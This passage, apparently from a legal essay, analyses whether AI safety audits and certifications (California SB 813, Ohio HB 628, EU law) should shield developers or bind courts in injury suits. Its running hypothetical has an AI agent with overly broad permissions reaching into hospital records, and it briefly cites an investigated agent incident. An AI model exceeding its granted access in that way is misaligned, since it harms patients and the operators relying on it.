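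Courts apply similar reasoning to government rules. Under the Restatements, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of case law, obeying a statute or regulation does not rule out negligence if a reasonable person would have done more. But in many states, breaking a safety rule can by itself establish a breach of duty if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. Under SB 813, by contrast, failing to meet one of the bill's standards does not create liability on its own.

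Medicine is the main exception to *The T.J. Hooper*, because the customary practice of competent doctors usually defines the standard of care in malpractice cases. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, doubt that AI developers will get similar deference, because AI engineers do not belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its own members. They also point out that custom deserves respect when it reflects long experience. Many AI standards are written before there is much experience of accidents to learn from.

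A study in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review* examines 107 court decisions that discuss industry standards for products ranging from ladders to motor vehicles. Courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely treated noncompliance as enough by itself to establish liability. The exceptions mostly came from statutes that gave compliance a special legal effect. In other cases, courts asked what a party was using the standard to prove and whether the standard suited the defendant and the risk.

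The date of a standard mattered in several of the cases. One court refused to treat an engineering standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry had known in 1974. Another let an injured person use a standard adopted after the machine was made, because it helped show that a safer design had been feasible. Other courts rejected workplace rules as evidence against manufacturers because the rules were addressed to employers.

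The study has clear limits. Hurwitz and Lu found the cases through keyword searches and do not present them as a comprehensive dataset. They disclose that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey discussion, which they then revised. At least one footnote merges the names of two different cases. Still, the main finding fits decades-old doctrine.

Pennsylvania goes further and excludes such evidence in one kind of case. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), which concerned a scaffold, its Supreme Court held that a manufacturer cannot use compliance with industry or government standards to show that a design was not defective when the jury is weighing the product's risks against its benefits. The court reasoned that compliance is evidence about the manufacturer's conduct, not the product. Section 8898.4(b) would make it hard to exclude evidence on that ground in California, since it applies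 to any action alleging that AI caused harm. This may be the clause's main practical effect, because a judge in a negligence case would very likely have found an audit relevant without it.

### How a report reaches the jury

A written report is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine a document. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public bodies. In a civil case, a party may introduce factual findings from a legally authorized investigation unless the opponent shows that the report is untrustworthy. To decide whether it is, judges consider how prompt the investigation was, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had a motive to slant the result.

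The leading case, *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), arose from the crash of a Navy training plane that killed the instructor and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, claiming the engine had lost power. The manufacturer blamed the pilots and offered in evidence a report by a Navy investigator, who thought pilot error was the most probable cause but could not rule out engine trouble. The U.S. Supreme Court held that "factual findings" include conclusions and opinions based on a factual investigation, so the jury could hear the investigator's view of the cause.

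The Court left open whether the exception also covers legal conclusions, and several federal appeals courts have since held that it does not. If a federal agency investigated the hospital incident, a trial judge would probably let the jury read its finding that broad permissions allowed the agent to delete the records, but exclude a statement that the developer was negligent.

Private auditors' reports are harder to admit as evidence because the auditors are not public offices. California has not yet designated any IVOs, so courts have not had to consider whether designation changes this. A developer might instead rely on the federal exception for regularly kept business records, which can include opinions. That exception also has a trustworthiness test, and a report that a company bought with lawsuits in mind might fail it. California's exceptions for business and official records cover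 acts, conditions and events, so an auditor's written opinion is harder to introduce in state court.

The safer course is to call the auditor as an expert witness. Under Federal Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Hurwitz and Lu found that much of the dispute over standards occurs when courts decide whether to admit expert testimony. Courts have excluded experts who cited a safety standard without applying it to the product. An auditor who could not explain how a set of tests supported a finding of "adequate" would also risk exclusion.

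The patient can sometimes avoid the hearsay problem by using the audit report only to prove what the developer knew. If the report recommended narrower permissions, the patient can offer that passage to show that the developer had been warned, and it does not matter whether the auditor was right.

### Indiana's panels and the English rule

Indiana has used expert opinions as nonbinding evidence since the 1970s. A patient who wants to sue a doctor there must usually take the claim to a medical review panel first. The panel has three voting members, all health care providers, and a lawyer who chairs it without a vote. Typically each side picks one provider and those two pick the third. After reading both sides' submissions, the panel gives an opinion on whether the evidence shows that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care. It may also report that the answer depends on a factual dispute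 that needs no medical expertise, such as what the doctor told the patient, and leave that to the court.

Under the Indiana statute, the panel's opinion is admissible but not conclusive, and either side may call the panel members to testify. But in practice, when a panel finds for the doctor, a patient without their own expert will usually lose before trial because they have nothing to rebut the panel's opinion.

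An AI audit would often have the same effect, and hiring an expert on AI agents could cost more than a plaintiff could recover for a modest injury. But an Indiana panel's opinion deserves more influence than an AI auditor's, because the panel examines the actual injury and hears from the patient. The auditor in the hospital case finished work three months before the break-in and heard only from the developer.

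English courts have been more wary of other people's conclusions. *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943) was a civil case about a car crash for which one driver had already been convicted of careless driving. The Court of Appeal refused to admit the conviction as evidence, reasoning that it was only another court's opinion, formed on evidence the civil court had not heard. Lord Diplock later said that lawyers generally considered the case wrongly decided, and Parliament reversed the rule for criminal convictions in 1968. It still applies to many findings by civil courts and public inquiries.

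English courts exclude some expert bodies' findings from evidence, but not all of them. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), which followed the crash of a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal admitted a report by the government's air accident investigators as expert evidence and left the trial judge to decide its weight. An English court would probably treat a technical report on an AI agent the same way, but a tribunal's ruling that the developer had broken its duties might be inadmissible.

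*Hollington* was right that a court should not adopt a conclusion without knowing its basis. But that is a reason to let the parties question the conclusion rather than to exclude it, because exclusion deprives the court of whatever the expert body learned.

### Whether juries will give audits the right weight

Jurors might defer to an audit because it has a state seal, or they might side with an injured patient and disregard a careful audit. In the 1890s, doctors argued that jurors would similarly trust X-rays without understanding their limits. Courts admitted X-rays anyway but required experts to authenticate and explain them. With audits, judges can exclude a report that would mislead more than it would help, or instruct the jury that passing an audit is not the same as taking reasonable care.

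They can do less about a jury that ignores a good audit. Unless the evidence is one-sided, a developer has no assurance that a demanding audit will count for anything in court, and would reasonably discount its value there when deciding whether to pay for one. Hurwitz and Lu cannot show how often juries ignore good audits, because they sampled judges' decisions about standards, not jury deliberations.

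### The hospital case under this rule

The auditor reported in March that the developer had followed its own framework. At trial, the developer calls the auditor to explain the findings. On cross-examination, the patient's lawyer establishes that the developer paid for the audit, that the auditor never saw the May update to the model, and that nobody asked what it would cost to limit the agent's permissions. The jury may still give the developer some credit for following its framework, though this has little to do with the permissions.

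Suppose the auditor also estimated the yearly chance of destroyed records at 1%, and the patient's expert estimates it at 2%. With the costs and losses used earlier, the broad permissions are reasonable under the Hand formula at 1% and negligent at 2%. The jury can accept either number, choose one in between, or find the developer negligent regardless of the estimates.

If the patient has no expert, the auditor's 1% may be the only estimate the jury hears, and the patient will probably lose even though the law treats that estimate as ordinary evidence. If a second patient was injured that night and has an expert, a different jury could reach the opposite verdict about the same agent and permissions.

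## The view that certification should shift the burden of proof

Some legislators would protect certified developers with a rebuttable presumption, for example that the developer took reasonable care. How much this helps a developer depends almost entirely on what evidence can overcome the presumption, and the bills differ widely on that.

### Two kinds of presumption

Courts have long presumed that a correctly addressed letter, once mailed, reached its recipient. Suppose the sender has to prove that the letter arrived, and the recipient testifies that it never did. Under a disappearing presumption, that testimony removes the presumption from the case, and the jury decides from the evidence alone. If the jurors cannot decide, the sender loses. Under a burden-shifting presumption, the recipient must persuade the jury that the letter never came, so undecided jurors must find for the sender.

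Evidence scholars associate the disappearing kind of presumption with James Bradley Thayer, who wrote in the 1890s, and the burden-shifting kind with Edmund Morgan, who wrote a generation or two later. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, presumptions in civil cases disappear by default. California's Evidence Code has both kinds.

A presumption matters most when it favors the party who would otherwise have to prove the point, which in a negligence case is the patient. A presumption that the developer took due care would change very little if the patient could overcome it by proving carelessness in the usual way. A legislature that wants to help developers has to go further. It can demand stronger proof, restrict what counts as a rebuttal, or extend the presumption to claims that don't depend on carelessness.

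The April 2025 clause in California's SB 813, which legislators later dropped, did none of these things. Under the wording that the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out, the patient could overcome the presumption of due care by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". That is close to a disappearing presumption, since the patient only had to introduce contrary evidence. Some judges, however, might have read "the court finds" as permission to weigh that evidence. Expert testimony that a reasonable developer would have limited the agent's permissions should have been enough to overcome the presumption.

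The clause would mainly have hurt patients with no expert witness, who would probably have lost anyway. It would not have affected California's strict liability for defective designs, under which a manufacturer can be liable no matter how careful it was.

### Ohio House Bill 628

Ohio's bill is much stronger. Representative Ty Mathews introduced it on December 11, 2025, according to the official summary, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026). It would let the state attorney general license IVOs to verify AI models and applications, but developers would not have to use one.

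The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would require a license applicant to name the risks it will verify and propose a definition of acceptable mitigation for each, with measurable targets. An Ohio verification would therefore be a finding that the system is acceptably safe in certain respects, unlike California's audit of compliance controls.

The presumption would apply in any civil action for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI system. It is a presumption "against liability" rather than of due care, so it also covers product-defect claims. The bill does not limit the presumption to developers, so the company that rented the agent could also invoke it. On a literal reading, the hospital could too, if the patient sued it for failing to back up its records.

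A defendant would have to meet three conditions:

1. A licensed IVO had verified the model or application, and the verification was in force when the injury occurred.
2. The injury arose from a risk that the IVO had a license to verify and did verify.
3. If the license covers only certain market segments, the system belonged to one of them.

The second condition improves on the California clause, which required only that the model have a certificate, whatever risks the certifier had examined. In Ohio, a verification about biological weapons would not help the developer of a network-maintenance agent. The condition would also cause disputes over which risk led to the harm. If the IVO verified the agent against unauthorized access to computer systems, the developer would attribute the kidney damage to that risk, and the patient would attribute it to a medication error.

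Once the presumption applies, the patient must prove two things by clear and convincing evidence, which in Ohio means enough to produce a firm belief. One is that the defendant engaged in at least one of six kinds of conduct:

- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtaining the verification through material misstatements or omissions
- failing to do what it had told the IVO it would do
- failing to meet an express condition of the verification
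- failing to disclose new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, material changes to the system's risks, or other information the IVO required
- failing to make corrections that the IVO had ordered

The other is that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury.

The list of grounds for rebuttal includes neither ordinary nor gross negligence, though a court might call the worst examples of gross negligence reckless. A patient who proves that the developer was careless has therefore not rebutted the presumption. The patient's lawyer could argue that the phrase "may be rebutted" allows other grounds, but the list would then have little purpose. The presumption is nearly conclusive for a developer that deals honestly with its IVO and is not reckless.

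Most of the listed failures do not require bad intent, so forgetting to report a material change would count. But the causation requirement makes even these failures hard for a plaintiff to use. Suppose the developer never told its IVO about the May update. The patient would have to show that the IVO, if told, would have demanded narrower permissions or withdrawn its verification, and that this would have prevented the break-in.

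Finding out what an agent did and why can also be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

The table shows how the California clause and the Ohio bill would apply to the patient's negligence claim if a licensed body had certified the agent against unauthorized access.

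| What the patient can prove | SB 813, April 2025 | Ohio HB 628 |
|---|---|---|
| The broad permissions were probably careless | The jury decides, and the patient can win | Developer wins |
| The broad permissions were almost certainly careless | The jury decides, and the patient can win | Developer wins |
| The developer also hid the May update, but disclosure would have changed nothing | The jury decides, and the patient can win | Developer wins |
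| The developer also hid the update, and disclosure would clearly have prevented the injury | The jury decides, and the patient can win | The presumption falls, and the jury decides |

On the earlier figures, leaving the permissions broad was negligent if the yearly risk of destroyed records was 2%. Under the Ohio bill, that calculation would matter only in the last row, because a patient who rebuts the presumption must still prove negligence or a defect, as usual.

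A milder rule than HB 628 would let the patient rebut the presumption by proving ordinary negligence, but only with clear and convincing evidence, a standard that judges in surveys have put at roughly 75% certainty. A patient who convinced the jury that the developer was 65% likely to have been careless would win under present law but lose under the milder rule. Under HB 628, the patient would lose even if the jury thought carelessness was 99% likely.

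The bill is tougher on the IVO than on the developer. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if a verified system causes material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, unless the public interest requires giving the IVO a chance to fix the problem. The IVO could therefore lose its license over the hospital incident while the developer kept its presumption, which depends on the verification in force on the day of the injury.

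Ohio is unlikely to enact any of this soon. The Ohio House of Representatives' committee record for *House Bill 628* shows three hearings, all in March 2026. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported on November 9 that the state would probably not pass AI rules before its December deadline. If the bill has not passed when the two-year session ends, it will lapse, and a sponsor would have to introduce it again.

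### The case for rewarding certification

The idea behind these bills comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* proposes that governments license private regulators that compete for clients. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball made the scheme voluntary. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. To give developers a reason to join, he proposed protecting them from lawsuits. His first choice was complete protection against claims over users' misuse of a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. That would not cover the hospital case, because nobody misused the agent.

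Ball also described a softer version, in which certified developers would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The presumption could apply only to very large harms, such as property damage above $500 million, or the legislature could offer it for all tort claims instead of complete protection. He accepted that some companies might then decline to join.

His main argument is about certainty. If legislators do nothing, he writes, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first substantive safety standards, in whatever cases reach them. The two hospital patients with opposite verdicts illustrate the problem. But a jury's verdict binds only the parties to that case. Only an appeal court can turn one dispute into a rule for the industry, and later courts and legislatures can correct that rule.

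Ball also objects to the cost of litigation. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. That comparison gives little support to HB 628. The vaccine program pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault, whereas the Ohio bill would make it harder for them to recover damages and would set up no fund to pay them.

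The argument about speed is stronger. An Ohio IVO could change its tests and technical requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change. No legislature could revise a statute that quickly, and an agent's capabilities may change several times in one legislative session. But an inadequate standard could remain in use for months before the attorney general rejected it.

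Hadfield testified for HB 628 on March 11, alongside Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. In a separate article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Hadfield argues that spending on oversight is a "rounding error" compared with the tens of billions going into building AI, and that licensed verification would attract money and talent to the science of measuring AI systems. That is a good reason to create demand for verification, but it doesn't show that the demand has to come from a presumption. Hadfield wrote the article in support of the federal Obernolte-Trahan bill, which would simply make audits compulsory, as the Illinois law does.

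A presumption is therefore worth considering mainly where legislators cannot or will not make verification compulsory. Even then, they need to know whether a smaller reward would be enough, and a pilot program in Connecticut will test one. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the program will run from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five IVOs. A verified developer can use its verification as evidence in private injury suits over risks that the state approved the IVO to verify.

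The Act expressly rules out any "presumption, inference or defense" for developers in "any such action", though it is unclear whether this covers private suits or only enforcement actions by the state. Fathom (2026) still welcomed the program and described its benefit to companies as "evidentiary support" in litigation. State officials must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and may consider how much of the industry took part. If developers join for this modest benefit, the case for Ohio's much larger one will be weak.

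### What critics say

One objection is that the developer chooses and pays the body whose approval protects it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

HB 628 requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, and the attorney general would have to write conflict-of-interest rules. But a developer could still look for a lax verifier. Ball argues that when a government revokes a verifier's license, all of the verifier's clients should lose their protection, so careful companies would avoid lax verifiers. This might work while there are many verifiers. If most of the industry used one or two, a regulator would hesitate to revoke a license because that would expose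 every major developer to lawsuits at once.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that a liability shield would discourage companies from looking for dangers, and this concern applies to Ohio's bill as well. The committee also feared that certification would set a ceiling on safety. Ohio's disclosure rules partly address these concerns, because a developer that finds a new risk and hides it can lose the presumption. But the rules also give developers less reason to look for risks, since a risk does not count as "newly identified" until someone finds it.

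Certification is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. When an audit is only evidence, the patient's expert can explain to the jury what the tests missed. Under HB 628, that testimony would not help the patient unless it also proved one of the six kinds of misconduct.

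Some tort scholars would change the law in the opposite direction. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes strict liability for certain AI harms, which would make the developer pay however careful it was. Weil worries that courts in negligence cases tend to focus on whether the developer skipped a specific, known precaution, and so overlook the larger decision to build and release a dangerous system. On that view, ordinary negligence law already holds developers to too low a standard, and HB 628 would excuse them from meeting even that standard.

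### Presumptions and safe harbors in state law

Colorado and Texas have enacted presumptions that favor AI companies, but neither would help a developer sued by an injured patient. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In an enforcement action by the attorney general, the court would presume reasonable care if the developer had complied with the Act's specific duties, such as giving customers certain documentation.

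That presumption never took effect because Colorado replaced the Act before its start date of June 30, 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and drops the duty of care that the presumption applied to.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 1, 2026, contains a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as the Act requires, and nobody has to pass an audit to get it. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and he or she would ordinarily have to prove a violation even without the presumption. The Act's main prohibitions also depend on the company's intent, not on how careful it was. The presumption is probably left over from an earlier draft that imposed a broad duty of care.

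Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law is a better precedent for private lawsuits. A business sued for allowing a data breach through poor security has an affirmative defense if its written security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The business has to prove this in court, where the other side can contest it, and no certificate settles the matter. Under HB 628, once the IVO had verified the system, the burden would instead fall on the injured person, who would have to prove that something had gone wrong between the developer and the IVO.

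### The European presumption against the manufacturer

European lawmakers have used presumptions to help the injured person. EU member states must write Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, into national law by December 9, 2026. Under it, a person injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

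Article 10 makes this easier by requiring a court to presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court order, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

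Manufacturers get no matching presumption for obeying the rules. This difference has some justification. If a product breaks a rule aimed at a particular danger and that danger then injures someone, the breach is good evidence of a defect. Compliance is weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that the product avoided the dangers rule-makers had thought of. American courts draw a similar distinction in negligence cases.

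The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims that do depend on fault. Courts would have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI system's behavior if the claimant proved the breach and it was reasonably likely to have influenced that behavior. The claimant would still have had to prove that the behavior caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

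Suppose the hospital is in Europe, the developer put the agent on the market after December 9, 2026, and the break-in happens the following June. Suppose also that a mandatory safety rule requires agents to have technical limits that keep them inside their customers' networks, and the patient shows that this agent had none. The court would presume that the agent was defective, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. The developer could offer a favorable audit as evidence, but the audit would have no special force.

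The patient would still have to connect the defect to the kidney damage. A court must presume causation when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, but a drug reaction is not the typical result of excessive network access. The patient might need to rely on another part of Article 10, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient would then have to show only that the defect likely caused the damage, and the court would presume causation unless the developer rebutted it.

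Whether the patient gets a presumption depends largely on which rule the developer broke. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but courts have not yet decided whether these duties count as product safety requirements under the Directive. If the developer had only failed to publish a required summary of its training data, the patient would get no presumption, because that rule is not meant to keep agents out of hospital records.

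## The view that findings against a developer should bind the court

European competition law goes further than a presumption, because a company cannot deny a breach of the competition rules in its customers' damages suits once a regulator has finally decided that the breach occurred. Under an AI version of this rule, a regulator's decision against a developer would be conclusive on the issues it covered, while a decision in the developer's favor would still be only evidence. The court would decide all other issues.

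### What a competition decision settles

The rule came from a dispute about ice cream. HB, the leading manufacturer in Ireland, lent shops freezers on condition that they kept only HB products in them. Mars wanted its own ice cream in those freezers and sued, but an Irish court ruled for HB in 1992. In 1998, while Mars's appeal was pending, the European Commission decided that HB's condition broke competition law where a shop had no other freezer. HB asked the EU courts to annul the decision, and a judge suspended it in the meantime.

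In *Masterfoods Ltd v HB Ice Cream Ltd* (2000), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Irish Supreme Court could not contradict the European Commission's decision, even while HB was challenging it. The Irish judges had to wait for the outcome of that challenge, unless they chose to ask the Court of Justice whether the decision was valid.

Article 16 of Regulation 1/2003 put this into legislation by barring national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same agreement or practice. They must also avoid conflicting with a decision the Commission is still considering, and may pause their own cases to do so. The Court of Justice upheld the arrangement against a fair-trial challenge in *Otis* (2012).

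Article 9 of the Damages Directive (2014/104) requires courts to treat an infringement as "irrefutably established" once their own country's competition regulator has found it in a final decision, meaning one that nobody can appeal any longer. A final decision by another member state's regulator counts as at least prima facie evidence, which is enough to prove the infringement if the company offers nothing against it.

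Only a narrow part of the regulator's finding binds the court. The directive's preamble, quoted in an Advocate General's opinion on BAILII, limits that part to the nature of the infringement and its scope, meaning which conduct the regulator condemned, which companies took part, and when and where it happened.

A Spanish case about fuel prices shows why it matters which findings a rule makes binding. Competition authorities found in 2001 and 2009 that the oil company Repsol had fixed retail prices at certain service stations. The owners of one station sued over contracts running from 1987 to 2009 and relied on both decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Actions for damages for infringements of the competition law provisions* (2026), a summary of its case law, Article 9 did not apply because both decisions had become final too early.

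The Court of Justice therefore decided, without applying the directive, how much weight the decisions should carry. If the infringement alleged in the lawsuit has exactly the same scope as the one the regulator found, the decision proves it unless the company can show otherwise. If the two overlap only in part, the decision only indicates that the facts in it are true. Wolters Kluwer's *No Binding Effect of NCA Decisions* points out that a narrow decision can even hurt claimants outside its scope, who may have to argue that the regulator should have gone further.

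In the UK, section 58A of the Competition Act 1998 makes a final infringement decision binding on a court hearing a damages claim based on it. Section 58 makes the regulator's findings of fact binding on the parties, unless the court directs otherwise.

Neither rule binds a court to a decision about a different company. Bernard Crehan had leased two pubs on terms that made him buy beer from a named brewer at list prices, and both pubs lost money. The Commission had never ruled on his landlord's leases, but it had said that similar leases from another company, Whitbread, met part of the test for an infringement. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *Inntrepreneur Pub Company (CPC) and others v Crehan* (2006) that this did not bind the trial judge. According to the case report in Estates Gazette, the Commission's view was evidence that a judge might find highly persuasive,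 but a judge who thought it wrong after hearing all the evidence could not defer to it.

A decision that one developer failed to contain its agents would therefore not bind a court hearing a claim against another developer, even if their test environments were nearly identical.

### What the claimant still has to prove

Enron's British coal business lost a damages claim even though it had a binding decision in its favor. The rail regulator had found that the freight company EWS charged Enron more than other customers for hauling coal in 2000, which put Enron at a disadvantage in competing for business from a power company. The regulator fined EWS £4.1 million. Enron's claim was for the lost chance of a four-year contract to supply the power company with coal.

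The specialist tribunal that heard the claim accepted that EWS had discriminated and that Enron would otherwise have got fair rates. But it found little sign that Enron had wanted the contract. Relatively junior employees had handled the bid, and nobody had followed it up. The power company did not open negotiations even though Enron's haulage prices were lower than EWS's. The claim failed because Enron had not proved that the discrimination caused it any loss. The appeal also failed (briefing on Mondaq, 2011).

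In *Enron Coal Services Ltd v English Welsh & Scottish Railway Ltd* (2011), the Court of Appeal explained which findings should bind, which makes the case useful to anyone drafting an AI statute. A company that disputes a finding essential to the infringement is disputing the infringement itself. But a company may have had no reason to contest an incidental finding before the regulator, or no practical way to appeal it, even though the finding could be worth millions in a later damages claim. Section 58 lets the court release the parties from such findings. The Court of Appeal also required a claimant to point to a clearly identifiable finding, not to passages from which one might be inferred.

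The EU courts also treat infringement and loss as separate questions. In 2020 the Commission fined the hotel company Meliá for contracts that treated customers differently according to where they lived. A Portuguese consumer association wanted documents from Meliá to prepare a damages claim. In January 2026 the Court of Justice held that the Commission's decision established the infringement, but that the association still had to show that harm and a causal link were plausible. Cartels between competitors are an exception, because the directive presumes that they cause harm unless the company proves otherwise.

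An AI statute could copy that exception for a type of failure that nearly always injures someone. Excessive permissions would be a poor candidate, since most agents that have them never break into anything.

### The American route

American courts can reach a similar result without a special statute through issue preclusion, which stops a party that has fully litigated an issue and lost from litigating it again. The rule applies only if the issue is the same, the first tribunal actually decided it, and the tribunal's decision depended on that issue.

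An agency's findings can also bind a court. In *United States v. Utah Construction & Mining Co.* (1966), a contractor and the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed over delays in building a facility. A contract appeals board decided the factual disputes, and the Supreme Court held that neither side could reopen them in court. An agency's findings have this effect if it acted "in a judicial capacity" and the parties had an adequate opportunity to argue their case.

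*University of Tennessee v. Elliott* (1986) extended the rule to state agencies whose decisions no court had reviewed. A Black university employee argued that disciplinary charges against him were racially motivated. A state administrative judge heard more than 100 witnesses and found no racial motive. The Supreme Court held that this finding could block the employee's later constitutional claim if Tennessee's courts would give it that effect. The finding did not block his claim under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, because Congress had meant courts to decide those claims for themselves. A legislature can therefore pass a statute that lets juries reconsider an AI regulator's findings.

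The hospital patient would not have been a party to any hearing about the agent, so the patient would also have to rely on *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, had sued Parklane over a misleading statement to shareholders and won after a four-day trial without a jury. The Supreme Court allowed shareholders who were suing separately to use that result, although they had taken no part in the earlier trial. They still had to prove injury and damages, much like claimants in competition cases.

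The Court left trial judges free to refuse preclusion when it would be unfair. Preclusion may be unfair if the company defended the first case weakly because little money was at stake, or if it won other cases on the same issue. It may also be unfair if the first tribunal denied the company procedures that could have changed the result, such as a chance to question important witnesses.

*B&B Hardware v. Hargis Industries* (2015) shows how closely the issue an agency decided must match the one before the court. A federal trademark board refused to register the name Sealtite for Hargis's construction fasteners because customers might confuse it with Sealtight, B&B's aerospace fastener. A jury in a separate lawsuit later found confusion unlikely. The Supreme Court held that the board's finding could bind the parties in that lawsuit, but only if the board had considered materially the same uses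 of the names. Similarly, an AI regulator that tested an agent on an office network would not have decided whether the agent was safe on a hospital network.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether someone who took no part in an agency hearing can use its findings to win damages from a company. State law usually governs injury claims, and states differ. Florida and Virginia, for example, generally still let only the original parties benefit from issue preclusion. The patient would have an easier argument if a state attorney general had sued the developer and won at trial, because the earlier decision would then be a court judgment, as in *Parklane*.

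### Why a favorable decision cannot bind the patient

Issue preclusion depends on the losing party having had a chance to argue its case. A developer that called witnesses, questioned the regulator's experts and could appeal has had that chance, but the patient has not, and may not yet have been injured when the regulator held its hearing.

*Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) shows how reluctant American courts are to bind people to the result of a case they weren't party to. Greg Herrick, who owned a vintage airplane, sued a federal agency for its technical documents and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then sued for the same documents with the same lawyer. Lower courts held that Herrick had "virtually represented" Taylor, so Taylor was bound by the result. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said that nonparties can be bound in a few situations, such as when they agree to be or when the first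 case was a class action with proper safeguards, but not merely because they share an interest with the loser.

A regulator answers to the public as a whole, may drop a case for lack of staff, and does not have to give individual patients a say in how it runs the hearing, so it does not represent each person the agent could injure. If courts treated it as though it did, a developer could block thousands of future claims by winning one hearing that none of the claimants knew about.

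The result is lopsided, and companies have reason to dislike it. In a 1957 article, the legal scholar Brainerd Currie imagined a train crash with 50 injured passengers who sue one at a time. The railroad wins the first 25 cases and loses the 26th. If the remaining 24 passengers can all rely on that one defeat, the railroad pays them even though 25 of the 26 juries found it blameless.

A developer that answers to several regulators faces the same problem. Suppose ten regulators hold separate hearings about one release, and each has a 20% chance of finding against the developer. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one adverse finding is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Real hearings would rely on much of the same evidence, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer would still need to win all ten to avoid an adverse finding. *Parklane* reduces this risk by letting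 judges refuse preclusion when earlier results conflict, and a statute that makes adverse findings binding should give judges the same discretion.

EU competition law is also lopsided, partly by design. In *Tele2 Polska* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a national regulator cannot declare that a company has not abused its market power. The regulator can only say that it sees no grounds for action, because a formal clearance might stop the Commission from finding an infringement later. The Commission can declare that the competition rules do not apply to a practice, and Article 16 would stop courts from contradicting that declaration, but the Commission has almost never used this power.

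### Whether AI Act decisions would bind

The EU's AI Act does not make Commission decisions binding in damages claims. The omission looks deliberate, since two EU technology laws from 2022, two years before the AI Act, expressly forbid national courts to contradict Commission decisions. These are the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

No court has settled whether a Commission decision under the AI Act binds national courts, but a claimant could still argue from *Masterfoods* that it does. That judgment came before Article 16 and rested on the general principles of legal certainty and the duty of national courts to cooperate with EU institutions. National courts also have no power to declare a Commission decision invalid. A German judge would find it hard to rule that a developer had complied with the AI Act after the Commission had decided that it had not.

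Even if findings against a developer bound the court, the claimant would gain less than in competition law. The Court of Justice held in 2001, in an earlier round of the Crehan litigation, that people harmed by a competition infringement can claim compensation, so a binding decision that an infringement occurred establishes one element of the claim. The AI Act creates no general right to compensation, so the patient would have to sue for negligence or a defective product. A decision that the developer had assessed its risks badly would not automatically prove either.

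The revised Product Liability Directive confirms this for defects. A court must consider a product recall or similar step by a safety regulator, but according to the directive's preamble, such a step alone does not create a presumption that the product was defective. The patient would have to rely on the separate presumption for breaches of mandatory safety requirements.

EU data protection law, by contrast, lets the regulator and the courts proceed independently. In case C-132/21, decided in January 2023, a Hungarian shareholder had asked a company for the recording of a meeting and received only the parts with his own voice. The data protection authority rejected his complaint, but when he also sued the company, a court found that it had violated his right of access. Another court, reviewing the authority's decision, asked the Court of Justice whose view prevailed. The Court answered that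 people may pursue both remedies at the same time and that neither has priority. Member states must make sure that the results do not undermine consistent protection, but the Court left the method to them.

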